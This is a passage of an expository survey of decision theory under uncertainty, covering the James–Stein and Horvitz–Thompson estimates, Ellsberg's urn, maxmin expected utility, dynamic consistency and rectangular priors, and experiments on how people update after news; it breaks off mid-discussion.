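A simplified version uses Berger's example of a company that measures three quantities: the reliability of a production process, the health of its employees and the financial return of a department. Each measurement is normal with variance 1, and the loss is the squared error. After the measurements, a fair draw picks the one quantity that the statistician has to estimate. The draw is ancillary because its probabilities do not depend on the quantities.

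Suppose the draw picks health. If she treats the draw as fixed, the obvious estimate is the health measurement itself, which has a risk of 1 and is admissible. The same is true if the draw picks reliability or finance.

Before the draw she can do better. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein found that multiplying all three measurements by

1 − 1 / (the sum of their squares)

gives a smaller total expected squared error than leaving them alone, whatever the true values are. Averaged over the draw, her risk is below 1 in every state, and it is 2/3 if all three true values are zero. The new estimate of health is worse than the plain measurement in some states, but in those states the gains on the other two quantities more than make up for it. "Report the measurement" is therefore admissible after every possible draw and inadmissible before it.

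Brown's own version concerned estimating the intercept in a regression with at least three explanatory variables. The usual least-squares estimate is admissible if the values of those variables are fixed, but inadmissible if they are random draws from a known normal distribution centred on zero, even though the draws are ancillary. Statisticians routinely treat such values as fixed, and many believed that their distribution could not matter.

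The paradox concerns the choice of a rule by its risk, and it does not show that the draw is evidence about health. It affects people who condition on the draw but use no prior. It does not affect a Bayesian whose prior probabilities add up to 1, because her best estimate of each quantity is the same before and after the draw. She also never reports the plain measurement, which is a limit of Bayes rules but not one itself.

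Berger and Wolpert use the James–Stein estimate to make the opposite point. If the three measurements are 0, 0.01 and 0.01, the multiplier is −4,999 and the estimates are 0, −49.99 and −49.99, which are absurd. Replacing a negative multiplier with zero prevents this and lowers the risk further. But they warn that a rule with excellent average performance may fail badly for particular samples, and that the failure may not always be so easy to spot. In his 2000 essay, Brown in turn asks Bayesians to find out how a rule performs across a suitable range of states, however they arrived at it.

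### Robins, Ritov and a known sampling design

James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov published a more consequential argument in 1997. Suppose a hospital wants to know what share of 1,000 patients recovered, but can follow up only some of them. It has a long record for each patient, and a computer uses the record to set the probability of follow-up. The probability is 0.9 for half of the patients and 0.1 for the other half. The hospital knows these probabilities because it wrote the program.

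Suppose 80 per cent of the first half recovered and 20 per cent of the second, so the true share is 50 per cent. The hospital will follow up about 450 patients from the first half, of whom 360 recovered, and 50 from the second, of whom 10 recovered. The share among the patients it followed is 370 out of 500, or 74 per cent. It can correct this by dividing each recovery by that patient's probability of follow-up:

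(360/0.9 + 10/0.1) / 1,000 = (400 + 100) / 1,000 = 50 per cent.

This is the *Horvitz–Thompson estimate*. It is right on average in every state, and here its typical error is about 3.1 percentage points.

The known probabilities of follow-up multiply the likelihood by a factor that does not depend on who recovered. Under the likelihood principle they therefore provide no evidence about recovery, and a statistician who follows it must estimate the share from the records and the observed outcomes alone. She could compare similar patients if the records were short. But when the records are so detailed that no two patients are alike, and recovery could depend on them in any way at all, Robins and Ritov showed that any method that ignores the probabilities is likely to be far off in some states, however large the sample. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate, which uses the probabilities, improves with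 sample size at a known rate in every state, provided that no patient's probability of follow-up is too close to zero.

Such a guarantee describes a rule before the data are seen, and it can't by itself make a particular estimate sensible. Berger retells a story by Debabrata Basu in which a circus owner wants the total weight of 50 elephants but will weigh only one. He plans to weigh Sambo, who is of average size, and multiply by 50. His statistician insists on a random choice and gives Sambo a probability of 99/100 and each of the others 1/4,900. Sambo is chosen, and the Horvitz–Thompson estimate for the whole herd is his weight times 100/99, barely more than the weight of one elephant. If the big elephant Jumbo had been chosen, the estimate would have been 4,900 times his weight. The method is still right on average. Basu was attacking the use of that property as a justification, not the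 ordinary use of the method in surveys.

A Bayesian can still take account of the hospital's follow-up probabilities through her prior. Berger and Wolpert allow that an investigator's choice of experiment may be evidence, and whoever wrote the follow-up program may have favoured patients who seemed likely to recover. She can then expect recovery to vary with the probability of follow-up, and estimate the two halves separately. If she instead believes that recovery is unrelated to that probability, she considers a state like the one above, in which the simple share is 24 points too high, very unlikely. A hospital with no grounds for that belief can protect itself by using the Horvitz–Thompson estimate.

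## Ambiguity and plans that people want to abandon, 1961 to 2011

A Bayesian can answer the hospital's question only if her beliefs are definite enough to form a single prior. Savage knew that people's beliefs are often vaguer than that. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, a book chapter on decision theory, quotes a 1957 letter in which he told the philosopher Karl Popper that he would adopt any good mathematical model of vagueness and indecision, "but I despair of finding one". Economists later built such models by replacing the single prior with a set of priors. Someone who uses a set of priors can choose the best plan for all the news she might receive, then want to abandon it after hearing some of that news.

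### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices that many reasonable people make deliberately but that no assignment of probabilities can explain. In his best-known example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person chooses between bets on the colour of a ball drawn from it at random.

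| Bet | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | 0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people Ellsberg asked preferred "red", which wins on exactly 30 of the balls in the urn, to "black", which might win on none. They also preferred "black or yellow", which wins on exactly 60, to "red or yellow", which might win on only 30. No single prior fits both preferences, because the first implies that red is more probable than black and the second implies the opposite.

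The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle. The bets on red and on black both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. The other two bets differ from them only in paying $100 in that case. Raising the yellow payoff by the same amount in both bets should not reverse their ranking, but it does.

Ellsberg wanted to know whether people would stand by such choices once they understood the conflict with Savage's postulates, so he offered the bets to leading theorists. The economists Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu chose as the postulates require. Raiffa tended to violate the postulates, felt guilty about it and went back to his analysis. Savage, whom Ellsberg tested in 1958, violated his own postulates and stood by his choices. A minority preferred the ambiguous bets, and Ellsberg considered them no less reasonable than the majority.

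Wald's minimax criterion does not explain the majority's choices if the state is the colour of the ball. Each of the four bets pays nothing in its worst state, so the criterion ranks them equally. Ellsberg proposed that people act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than they believe. In his rule, a person takes a weighted average of two figures: the bet's expected payoff under her best estimate of the probabilities, and its lowest expected payoff under any estimate she finds reasonable. If her best estimate is 30 black balls and she weights the two figures equally, she values "red" at $33, "black" at $17, "red or yellow" at $50 and "black or yellow" at $67.

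### Ranking acts by their lowest expected utility

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a related rule a foundation like the one Savage had given expected utility. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, suggested that a person with too little information to form one prior considers a whole set of them, C. She values an act f by its lowest expected utility:

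J(f) = the minimum over π in C of [Σ over s of π(s) × u(f(s))].

Here f(s) is the result of the act in state s, and u is the utility of that result. For the urn, C can contain one prior for each number of black balls from 0 to 60. If utility is proportional to money, "red" is worth $33 under all these priors. "Black" is worth nothing in its worst case, when no ball is black. "Red or yellow" is worth $33 in its worst case, when 60 balls are black, and "black or yellow" is worth $67 whatever the mix. Ranking the bets by their lowest values gives both of the majority's preferences. Ellsberg's equal-weight compromise gives the same figures as this rule does when C is narrowed to the priors for 15 to 45 black balls.

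Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms about preferences. The standard *independence* axiom requires that a person who prefers option f to option g also prefer a coin toss between f and h to a coin toss between g and h, for any option h. They thought this ignores hedging. A bet on black or a bet on yellow could have no chance of winning, but a coin toss between the two wins with probability 1/3 whatever is in the urn. A coin toss between red and yellow might win with a probability of only 1/6. Someone can therefore prefer red to black, yet prefer a coin toss between black and yellow to one between red and yellow.

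They kept the independence axiom only for cases where h gives the same result in every state, and added an axiom of *uncertainty aversion*, which says that if two acts are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. These axioms and some more familiar ones hold exactly when the person ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of priors. Unless she is indifferent between all acts, only one such set fits her preferences.

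Gilboa and Schmeidler also connected their theorem to Wald, who had called minimax reasonable when a prior "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter". If C is the set of distributions that are possible in a statistical problem, their axioms provide a basis in preferences for Wald's criterion, by which they meant minimax loss rather than Savage's minimax regret. But the axioms only cover preferences among acts at a single moment, not what a person should do when she learns something.

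### "The ball is not yellow"

Suppose the person has chosen "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". Someone then looks at the ball and tells her only whether it is yellow.

1. Before the news, her bet is worth at least $67, and "red or yellow" is worth at least $33.
2. If the ball is yellow, both bets pay $100, so she has no reason to swap.
3. If the ball is not yellow, she updates each prior by Bayes's theorem. With b black balls in the urn, 30 + b balls are not yellow, so the probability of red is 30/(30 + b). It ranges from 1/3, when b is 60, to 1, when b is 0. The probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3.
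4. "Black or yellow" now wins only on black, so its lowest expected payoff is 0. "Red or yellow" now wins only on red, and its lowest expected payoff is $33. She wants to swap.

The reversal occurs for any range for the number of black balls that is centred on 30, however narrow, so it does not depend on extreme priors. If she knows that the urn has 29, 30 or 31 black balls, she still prefers "black or yellow" before she learns that the ball is not yellow. Afterwards, her lowest expected payoff is $49.18 for "red or yellow" and $49.15 for "black or yellow", so she switches.

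It can also cost her money. If a dealer offers to swap the bets for $5 after "not yellow", she accepts, because the swap raises her lowest expected payoff from $0 to $28. Overall, she gains $95 if the ball is red, loses $5 if it is black and gains $100 if it is yellow. If she had chosen "red or yellow" at the start, she would have been $5 better off with a red or black ball and no worse off with a yellow one.

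No method of updating can remove the difficulty on its own. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) compares the two pairs of bets as separate problems. Once the person hears "not yellow", she faces the same choice in both, between $100 on red and $100 on black. To carry out Ellsberg's majority choices, she must take red in one problem and black in the other. Her choice must then depend on what a yellow ball would have paid, even though she knows the ball is not yellow.

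A person satisfies *consequentialism* if her choices depend only on what can still happen. If she makes Ellsberg's choices, she cannot satisfy both consequentialism and dynamic consistency when she hears "not yellow". Savage's link between plans and later choices relied on both consequentialism and the sure-thing principle.

The problem also arises in games. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (2014) describes a game in which a player who maximises his lowest expected payoff plans one move but prefers another when his turn comes. His best move can therefore differ between the game's normal and extensive forms.

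### Two criteria for a set of priors

Statisticians often write Γ, the Greek capital gamma, for a set of priors. They have two ways to apply the worst case to it, which Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, sets side by side. A decision maker who uses *ex ante gamma-minimax* chooses a whole rule d to minimise

the maximum over π in Γ of r(π, d),

where r(π, d) is the rule's average risk under the prior π. One who uses *conditional gamma-minimax* waits for the sample x, updates every prior and chooses an action a to minimise

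the maximum over π in Γ of [Σ over s of π(s | x) × L(s, a)].

If Γ contains a single prior, both criteria give the Bayes decision rule. If it contains every prior, ex ante gamma-minimax is Wald's minimax criterion, because a rule's highest average risk then equals its highest risk in any state.

In the two-state example, the signal is right with probability 0.7 in state 0 and 0.9 in state 1. Suppose the decision maker's prior probability for state 1 can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. The minimax plan has a risk of 0.25 in both states, so its average risk is 0.25 under every prior. No rule has a lower worst-case average risk, because this range includes the least favourable prior of 1/4.

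If she waits for the signal, updating gives these ranges:

- after signal 1, the probability of state 1 lies between 0.25 and 0.96;
- after signal 0, it lies between 0.02 and 0.56.

After signal 1, the worst expected loss is 0.75 for action 1 and 0.96 for action 0. Choosing by a fair coin toss has an expected loss of 0.5 whatever the probability is, so she tosses a coin. She does the same after signal 0, because that range of probabilities also includes one half. Her worst expected loss is then 0.5, twice the plan's 0.25.

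The disagreement depends on how wide the set of priors is.

| Priors for state 1 | Ex ante plan | Worst average loss | Conditional choices | Worst average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.7 | follow the signal | 0.24 | follow the signal | 0.24 |
| 0.1 to 0.7 | action 0 after signal 0, action 1 with probability 5/6 after signal 1 | 0.25 | action 0 after signal 0, coin toss after signal 1 | 0.43 |
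| 0.1 to 0.9 | action 0 after signal 0, action 1 with probability 5/6 after signal 1 | 0.25 | coin toss after either signal | 0.50 |

If the priors range from 0.3 to 0.7, they all support the same choice of action after any given signal, so the timing does not matter. A planner who can narrow her priors this far before she sees the data avoids the problem.

### News that widens the range of probabilities

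Either signal in the two-state example narrows the range of probabilities, from a width of 0.8 to 0.71 after signal 1 or 0.55 after signal 0. The decision maker abandons her plan even though she has become less uncertain in this sense. In other problems, every possible result of an experiment widens the range, an effect called *dilation* that Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed in 1993.

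Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, repeat a simple example from the statistician Peter Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in any way. The two results may always match, for instance, or always differ. Before the first toss, the probability of heads on the second is 1/2. After the first toss lands heads, it is 1 if the results always match and 0 if they always differ, so it can be anything from 0 to 1. The same is true if the first toss lands tails. (The paper gives the range from 0 to 1 as the belief before the first toss, but with a fair coin it arises only afterwards.)

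Their second example is a decision problem, restated here in medical terms. A doctor knows that two thirds of her patients have an infection. A laboratory offers her a free test, but nobody knows how its result relates to the infection. She has to say whether the patient is infected, and a wrong answer has a loss of 1. Her best plan is to ignore the test and always say "infected", which has an expected loss of 1/3. But if she sees a result and updates all her priors, the probability of infection can be anything from 0 to 1. Under the conditional criterion she then tosses a coin, which has an expected loss of 1/2.

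She knows in advance that either result will have this effect. If she expects to choose by the conditional criterion, she should refuse the free test and even pay up to 1/6 to avoid seeing the result, which a Bayesian never has a reason to do.

Grünwald and Halpern consider dilation itself quite reasonable, because the doctor does not know whether a positive result makes infection more or less likely. The harm comes from combining the wide range with a worst-case criterion. They also examine whether a person's probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that they match how often the event happens when she states them. The doctor would state "between 0 and 1" after every test, yet exactly two thirds of the tested patients would have the infection. By this standard, she does better to keep her original probability and ignore the result.

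### Restricting the set of priors

Epstein and Schneider (2003) identified which sets of priors allow a person to be averse to ambiguity without ever reversing a plan. These sets satisfy a condition called *rectangularity*. Any prior over the urn can be split into a probability for the news ("yellow" or "not yellow") and the probabilities of the colours given each piece of news. A set is rectangular if combining the news probability from one prior with the updated probabilities from others always gives a prior that is also in the set.

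Grünwald and Halpern prove that if the set of priors is rectangular and every prior gives every possible observation a positive probability, the best plans and the best choices after the data coincide, whatever the losses are. Nature then gains nothing by picking a new prior after each observation, because the set already contains a single prior with the same effect. The condition is not necessary, since they also give a set of two priors that is not rectangular but produces no conflict because the observation is pure noise.

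The urn's priors are not rectangular for the news "yellow or not". One of them has no yellow balls, so "not yellow" is certain. Another has no black balls, so red is certain given "not yellow". Combining the first prior's probability of "not yellow" with the second's probability of red given "not yellow" produces an urn with 90 red balls, although the person knows that it has 30. If she adds all such combinations, she obtains the *rectangular hull* of her set, in which the probability of red ranges from 1/9 to 1. Under this larger set, the lowest expected payoff is $0 for "black or yellow" and $33 for "red or yellow", so she prefers "red or yellow" both before and after the news. This removes the reversal, but it also removes one of Ellsberg's two preferences, because the larger set ignores the fact that exactly 30 balls are red, which made "black or yellow" attractive.

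*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) uses the rectangular hull to repair an inconsistency of this kind. In the two-state example, the hull contains a distribution in which state 1 has probability 0.25 after signal 1 and 0.56 after signal 0, so the signal is misleading. Against this larger set, the worst expected loss of the minimax plan rises from 0.25 to 0.65, and the best plan is to toss a coin after either signal. The decision maker is now consistent, but only because she plans from the start to ignore the signal. Lim objects to beliefs that enter a person's set in this way, and argues that only prior sets with a particular structure justify the conditional criterion.

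Rectangularity also depends on what is announced. The original urn priors are rectangular for an announcement of whether the ball is red, because red has probability 1/3 under all of them and the split between black and yellow can be anything. A person with these priors can plan for that announcement without later wanting to reverse her plan. She would need a different set of priors for the announcement about yellow.

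The restriction is most natural when a person's uncertainty about the news is separate from her uncertainty about what will follow it. An investor may have one range of probabilities for next month's inflation figure and another for how the market will respond to each figure, with no reason to link them. The restriction is least natural in Wald's problems, where the state determines both the loss and the distribution of the data, and so links the probabilities after different samples. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, found a similar condition for a model in which a person gives weight to all her priors, not just the worst.

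### Updating so as to keep the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff keep both Ellsberg's choices and dynamic consistency. In their method, the person applies Bayes's theorem to only some of her priors, which depend on the news, her preferences and the options she had. Suppose she planned to hold "black or yellow" and hears "not yellow". She can set aside every prior with fewer than 20 black balls. The lowest probability of black is then 20/50, or 40 per cent, while the lowest probability of red is still 30/90, or 33 per cent, so she keeps her bet.

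In the problem where yellow pays nothing, she planned to bet on red. After learning that the ball is not yellow, she can update all her priors, including those with fewer than 20 black balls, and still prefer red. The urn, the news and the remaining payoffs are the same in both problems, but the lowest probability she gives black is 0 in this problem and 40 per cent in the other. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* makes the same comparison with an urn of 120 balls. The later *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends the method to other models, including minimax regret with a set of priors.

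The updated set is hard to interpret as a belief. Learning that the ball is red or black doesn't rule out an urn with ten black balls, and the person excludes that urn only because including it would make her want to swap. The method is easier to defend as a description of how she should act, which is on the priors that justified the whole plan.

In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen defended a more direct way of keeping a plan, which he called *resolute choice*. A resolute person carries out the plan without adjusting her beliefs. She treats the fact that it was the best plan available as a reason to act, even if she would choose differently when facing the choice afresh. In the two-state example, her worst expected loss is 0.25. With the urn, she keeps a bet that was worth at least $67 when she made it and declines to pay the dealer $5 to swap it.

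Suppose she falls ill after hearing "not yellow", and a colleague with the same priors takes over. The colleague made no plan, and if she looks only at the possible payoffs from now on, she takes the bet on red. Two people with the same information and options then choose differently because only one had made a plan. A defender of resolute choice can reply that the colleague should work out the plan she would have made and follow it. But then the ex ante criterion justifies the choice whether or not she made a plan.

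### Foreseeing the change of mind

A person can instead accept that she will want to change course, and plan around it. She starts at the end of the decision tree, works out what she will choose after each piece of news, and then compares only the plans she will really carry out. The economist Marciano Siniscalchi developed a theory of this approach, called *consistent planning*, for ambiguity in 2011.

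This protects her from the dealer, because she foresees that if she takes "black or yellow" she will pay $5 to swap after "not yellow", so she takes "red or yellow" at once. But she gives up a bet worth at least $67 for one worth at least $33, and would pay up to $33 not to hear whether the ball is yellow. In the two-state example, the signal doesn't help her, since she will toss a coin after seeing it. If she could hand the decision to a machine that follows the minimax plan, the signal would lower her worst expected loss from 0.5 to 0.25.

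The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein built a 2009 critique on consequences like these. They argued that people who are averse to ambiguity must either make inconsistent choices, refuse free information or update their beliefs in ways that depend on options they no longer have. They thought it more plausible that Ellsberg's choices are mistakes. In their view, people are right to be wary when someone who may know more offers them a bet, but they carry this habit over to an urn that nobody has rigged.

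Siniscalchi replied in the same journal that refusing free information reflects a trade-off. Information keeps its value under ambiguity, but receiving it also gives the person a chance to depart from her plan, and the loss of commitment can outweigh the benefit of the information. The two-state example supports his description, since the signal is valuable only to someone who can bind herself to her plan. The example does not show whether a rational person should need to bind herself against her own later judgement.

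Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agreed with the critique that economists had been unclear about whether their models describe what people do or what they should do. If Ellsberg's choices are just one more anomaly, it is odd to assume strict rationality everywhere else in the model. But he did not accept the critique's conclusion, and thought the dynamic difficulties were not fatal. If aversion to ambiguity is rational, then people may really have difficulty coping with ambiguity over time, and theorists may have to accept that.

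His own objection was that a theorem like Gilboa and Schmeidler's redescribes a person's choices without explaining them. A set of priors that reproduces her behaviour need not be the set she finds reasonable. He preferred to start from incomplete preferences, following Truman Bewley and Walley. In that approach, a person judges one act better than another only if it is better under every prior she considers reasonable, and otherwise makes no judgement.

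These judgements stay consistent after updating. If an act is better under every prior after every piece of news, it was also better under every prior beforehand. In the urn example, the person does not rank "black or yellow" against "red or yellow" before or after learning "not yellow", so she has no ranking to reverse, though she still has to pick a bet.

For such choices, Nehring proposed that she look for *robustness*. He illustrated this with a version of Pascal's wager in which each of many rival gods rewards only his own followers.

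| Life | Its own god exists | Another god exists | No god exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the faiths | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Secular | – | −10 | 0 |

If any god exists, the secular life gives −10. A faith is better than the secular life only if its god has a probability above 1/20. The evidence for all the gods is alike, so a person has no more reason to pick one faith than another. With more than 20 faiths, their gods cannot all have a probability above 1/20, and picking a faith at random is worse than the secular life whether or not a god exists. Nehring concludes that the person should choose the secular life.

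The argument fails if only one faith is available, so her choice between that faith and the secular life can depend on options she does not take. Chernoff had objected to minimax regret for this reason. Nehring accepts the dependence because he regards robustness as a property of choosing an act from a particular set of options, not of the act itself.

### When the opponent chooses

Grünwald and Halpern trace the disagreement between planning and waiting to two games. In both, a bookie picks a probability distribution from the set and wants the decision maker to lose as much as possible. He picks it before anyone sees the data in one game and after he has seen the data in the other.

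They prove that ex ante gamma-minimax gives the right strategy when the bookie picks before the data, and conditional gamma-minimax when he picks afterwards. Each strategy is right in its own game both before and after the observation. On this account, the decision maker is inconsistent only if she switches from one game to the other. Information can also hurt her on this account, because a bookie who picks after the data learns the result too, and it may be more useful to him than to her.

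Their variant of the Monty Hall problem shows how much the two games can differ. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. The contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. If the car is behind door 1, he can open either of the other doors, and the contestant does not know how he chooses. The contestant can then switch to the remaining door for a small fee. The best plan is to switch every time, which wins the car two times in three. But once the host opens door 2, the probability that the car is behind door 1 can be anything from 0 to 1/2. A contestant who applies the conditional criterion at that point switches slightly less than half the time and wins about half the time.

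Nobody can remove the black balls from Ellsberg's urn after hearing "not yellow", or change the host's habits after hearing which door he opened. The ex ante game describes such cases better. The other game suits a decision maker whose opponent can respond to the same news, such as a firm that reads a market report on the same day as a rival that can still change its prices.

Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge that most decision makers face no bookie. These decision makers know only that the distribution lies in some set, and they want protection. The ex ante game gives a reason to protect the whole plan against one fixed distribution, but it doesn't justify worst-case reasoning to someone who dislikes it. In the game's solution, the best action after signal 1 also depends on what the decision maker would have done after signal 0. Followers of the likelihood principle reject this dependence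 on unseen data.

### Choices that look Bayesian

If a person does choose whole rules in advance, an observer may be unable to tell that she is averse to ambiguity. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, drew this conclusion from Wald's theorem that, under suitable conditions, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior. The preferences of a Waldian, his term for someone who uses Wald's approach, may conflict with expected utility, but she always chooses as if she were maximising it, even when she uses the minimax criterion. In the two-state example, an observer who sees the minimax plan cannot rule out that a Bayesian with a prior of 1/4 for state 1 chose it.

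The difference matters for financial markets. James Dow and Sérgio Werlang showed in 1992 that an investor who is averse to ambiguity may refuse to trade an asset over a wide range of prices. Suppose the asset pays $100 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6, and nothing otherwise. She buys it below $30, sells it above $60 and does nothing in between, while a Bayesian with a probability of 0.45 is willing to buy at any price below $45 and sell at any price above. But in Dow and Werlang's model the investor knows the price when she trades. In *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, Greinecker and Kuzmics (2020) studied markets in which investors place orders before they know the price, so that each investor chooses a rule with the price as its data. They showed that whatever an ambiguity-averse investor does in such a market, someone who maximises expected utility could do too.

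Raiffa had already used a coin against Ellsberg's choices in a comment published alongside the 1961 article. A similar coin toss complicates experiments. Suppose an experimenter asks a subject to choose from both of Ellsberg's pairs and then tosses a fair coin to decide which choice to pay. A subject who chose "red" and "black or yellow" wins with probability 1/2 whatever the colour of the ball, because exactly one of her two bets wins. The same is true of a subject who chose "black" and "red or yellow". A Bayesian who thinks all three colours equally likely is indifferent among all combinations of choices. The majority's answers therefore fit a single prior, provided that the subject evaluates both answers together.

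*Randomize at your own Risk* points out that arguments of this kind assume that the subject combines her decisions and that the uncertainty about the colour resolves before the coin toss. If she instead values each bet as it will look after the coin lands, "red" is worth $33 and "black or yellow" $67, an average of $50. The opposite choices are worth $0 and $33, an average of $17, so the coin no longer hedges anything and she strictly prefers the majority's answers.

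## Laboratory tests of planning and acting under ambiguity, 2000 to 2026

Someone with Ellsberg's preferences who learns that the ball is not yellow cannot satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism. Dynamic consistency requires her to keep to the choice she made before the news, while consequentialism requires her to ignore what a yellow ball would have paid. Since 2000, experimenters have counted how many people follow each requirement.

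### Betting again after "not yellow"

*An experimental study of updating ambiguous beliefs* (Cohen, Gilboa and colleagues, 2000) compared two ways of updating a set of priors. In *full Bayesian updating*, a person updates every prior. In *maximum likelihood updating*, she first discards every prior except those that made the news most probable. The urn was Ellsberg's, with blue balls in place of black. The news "not yellow" is most probable if the urn has no yellow balls, in which case blue balls outnumber red ones by two to one. After this news, a person who judges each bet by its worst case therefore bets on blue under maximum likelihood updating and on red under full Bayesian updating.

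The 106 subjects were economics students, and their prize of 1,000 francs was hypothetical. Seventy made Ellsberg's majority choices. After the news, 42 of these 70 chose red, 17 chose blue and 11 were indifferent or could not decide. The experimenters assumed that subjects would ignore what a yellow ball would have paid, so they asked about only one pair of bets after the news and did not test consequentialism.

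Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort tested both pairs of bets in *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment* (2009 working paper, published in a journal in 2012). In Mannheim, 90 subjects saw a bucket of 30 table tennis balls, of which 10 were yellow and the rest blue or green in an unknown proportion. They chose between a bet on yellow and a bet on blue, and between "yellow or green" and "blue or green". They then made the same two choices for the case in which the ball was not green. Each winning bet paid €4. The researchers dropped six subjects who reported no confidence in at least one answer, because an indifferent person can switch bets without contradicting herself.

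Of the other 84 subjects, 77 per cent satisfied consequentialism and 32 per cent satisfied dynamic consistency. The second test is harder, since random answers would pass it only a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for the first. But subjects who were not neutral towards ambiguity passed it only 12 per cent of the time, less often than random answers would. Of the 46 ambiguity-averse subjects, 35 satisfied only consequentialism, 6 satisfied only dynamic consistency and 5 satisfied neither.

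### A plan that removes the ambiguity

In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2021) gave 157 subjects in Rotterdam a real signal, whereas the Mannheim subjects had only imagined the news. A bag held 200 numbered cards, of which 66 were red and 134 were blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Half the cards of each colour had odd numbers and half had even numbers. For a €10 prize, subjects first chose which colour to bet on if the drawn card was odd and which if it was even. They then learned whether it was odd or even and chose a colour again.

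A subject who plans to bet on blue for odd cards and yellow for even cards wins on exactly 67 of the 200 cards, because having more blue cards in the bag adds as many winning odd cards as it removes winning even ones. Betting on red for both wins on only 66. Once she is told the card is odd, however, blue could win on anywhere from 1 to 67 of the 100 odd cards, while red wins on 33. She bets on blue if she keeps to her plan, but switches to red if she considers only the odd cards and judges each bet by its worst case.

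To test consequentialism, the experimenters compared a participant's choice after the signal with her bet on a separate bag of 100 unnumbered cards, for which she had made no earlier plan. The comparison is valid only if she regards the two bags as alike, even though different people filled them.

| Share of subjects | Mannheim | Rotterdam | Rotterdam, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist, all | 77% | 73% | – |
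| Consequentialist, ambiguity-averse | 76% | 74% | – |
| Dynamically consistent, all | 32% | 66% | 39% |
| Dynamically consistent, ambiguity-averse | 13% | 53% | 18% |

Most of the apparent disagreement between the two experiments on dynamic consistency comes from 43 Rotterdam subjects who planned to bet on red in both cases. Their plan was worse than combining blue and yellow by one card in 200, or 5 cents on average. Someone who avoids ambiguity by always choosing red has no reason to switch and so passes both tests. Bleichrodt and colleagues think these subjects took a mental shortcut, and the last column does not count them as consistent. The clearest evidence comes from the 22 ambiguity-averse subjects who planned to combine blue and yellow. After the signal, 17 of them switched to red and 4 kept to the plan.

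The Rotterdam subjects did not know when they made their plans that they would choose again, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have foreseen changing their minds. *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2021) sorts subjects who depart from expected utility into three types: resolute choosers, consistent planners (whom it calls sophisticated) and naive people, who fail to foresee that they will abandon their plans. It rejects the hypothesis of Bayesian updating for more than half of its subjects.

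A planner cannot use these counts to decide which principle to follow. The 17 people who switched to red may have had a reason they would defend, or may not have noticed they were giving up a better plan. Savage changed his answer to Allais's problem after he saw which principle it broke. Neither the Mannheim nor the Rotterdam experimenters showed their subjects such a conflict and let them reconsider. In Mannheim, subjects who broke one or both principles lost more confidence between their first two answers and their last two than subjects who kept both.

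### Hedging across paid choices

Paying subjects for several answers can create the consistency an experiment is trying to measure. In Mannheim, all the balls came from the same bucket, so a subject could hedge by giving different answers to the last two questions. If, given "not green", she bets on yellow in one question and on "blue or green" in the other, she can expect an average of one win whatever the bucket contains, because the chances of yellow and blue add up to 1. If she bets on yellow both times, she can expect an average of only two thirds of a win in the worst case.

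The experimenters would record the mixed answers as dynamic consistency, because they match Ellsberg's majority choices before the news. Of the 46 ambiguity-averse subjects, only the 6 who were dynamically consistent gave these answers. Hedging therefore cannot explain why most subjects abandoned their earlier choices, though it might explain why some of the 6 kept theirs.

Paying subjects for one answer picked at random does not prevent hedging, because the random pick can itself serve as a hedge, like the coin toss between Ellsberg's two pairs of bets. A subject who is averse to ambiguity may then look neutral. *Randomize at your own Risk* reports an experiment in which more than 400 subjects, in five treatments, chose between bets on a bag with one red and one blue chip and bets on a bag of two chips, each of which could be either colour. About half of the ambiguity-averse subjects treated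 the questions as one combined problem, and the other half considered each one separately.

In Rotterdam, each subject started by drawing a sealed envelope that contained the one decision she would be paid for. Because the payment lottery was over before the first question, she had a reason to treat each decision as if it were the only one.

Asking only for a complete plan can also mislead experimenters about what subjects choose after a signal. The Rotterdam experimenters deliberately gave subjects a plan that removed the ambiguity, and then asked again after the signal. If they had saved time by asking only for the plan and treating each part of it as the subject's choice after hearing "odd" or "even", they would have recorded blue or yellow for 17 ambiguity-averse people who actually chose red.

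### Messages that may be false

Other experiments study how people respond to information of unknown reliability. Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, asked 91 Princeton students to value a bet that paid $20 if they guessed the colour of a ball from an urn holding 50 balls of each of two colours. A computer then reported the ball's colour, but the report was true only if a chip from a second container, which held an unknown mix of two colours, was a particular colour. The experimenters paid students for one randomly chosen question, and used different urns and colours for each question to make hedging harder.

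If a subject thinks the message could be right anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent of the time, either message should widen her probability of red from exactly 0.5 to a range from 0.2 to 0.8, an effect called dilation. Under a worst-case criterion, she should then value the bet less after receiving the message and pay to avoid it.

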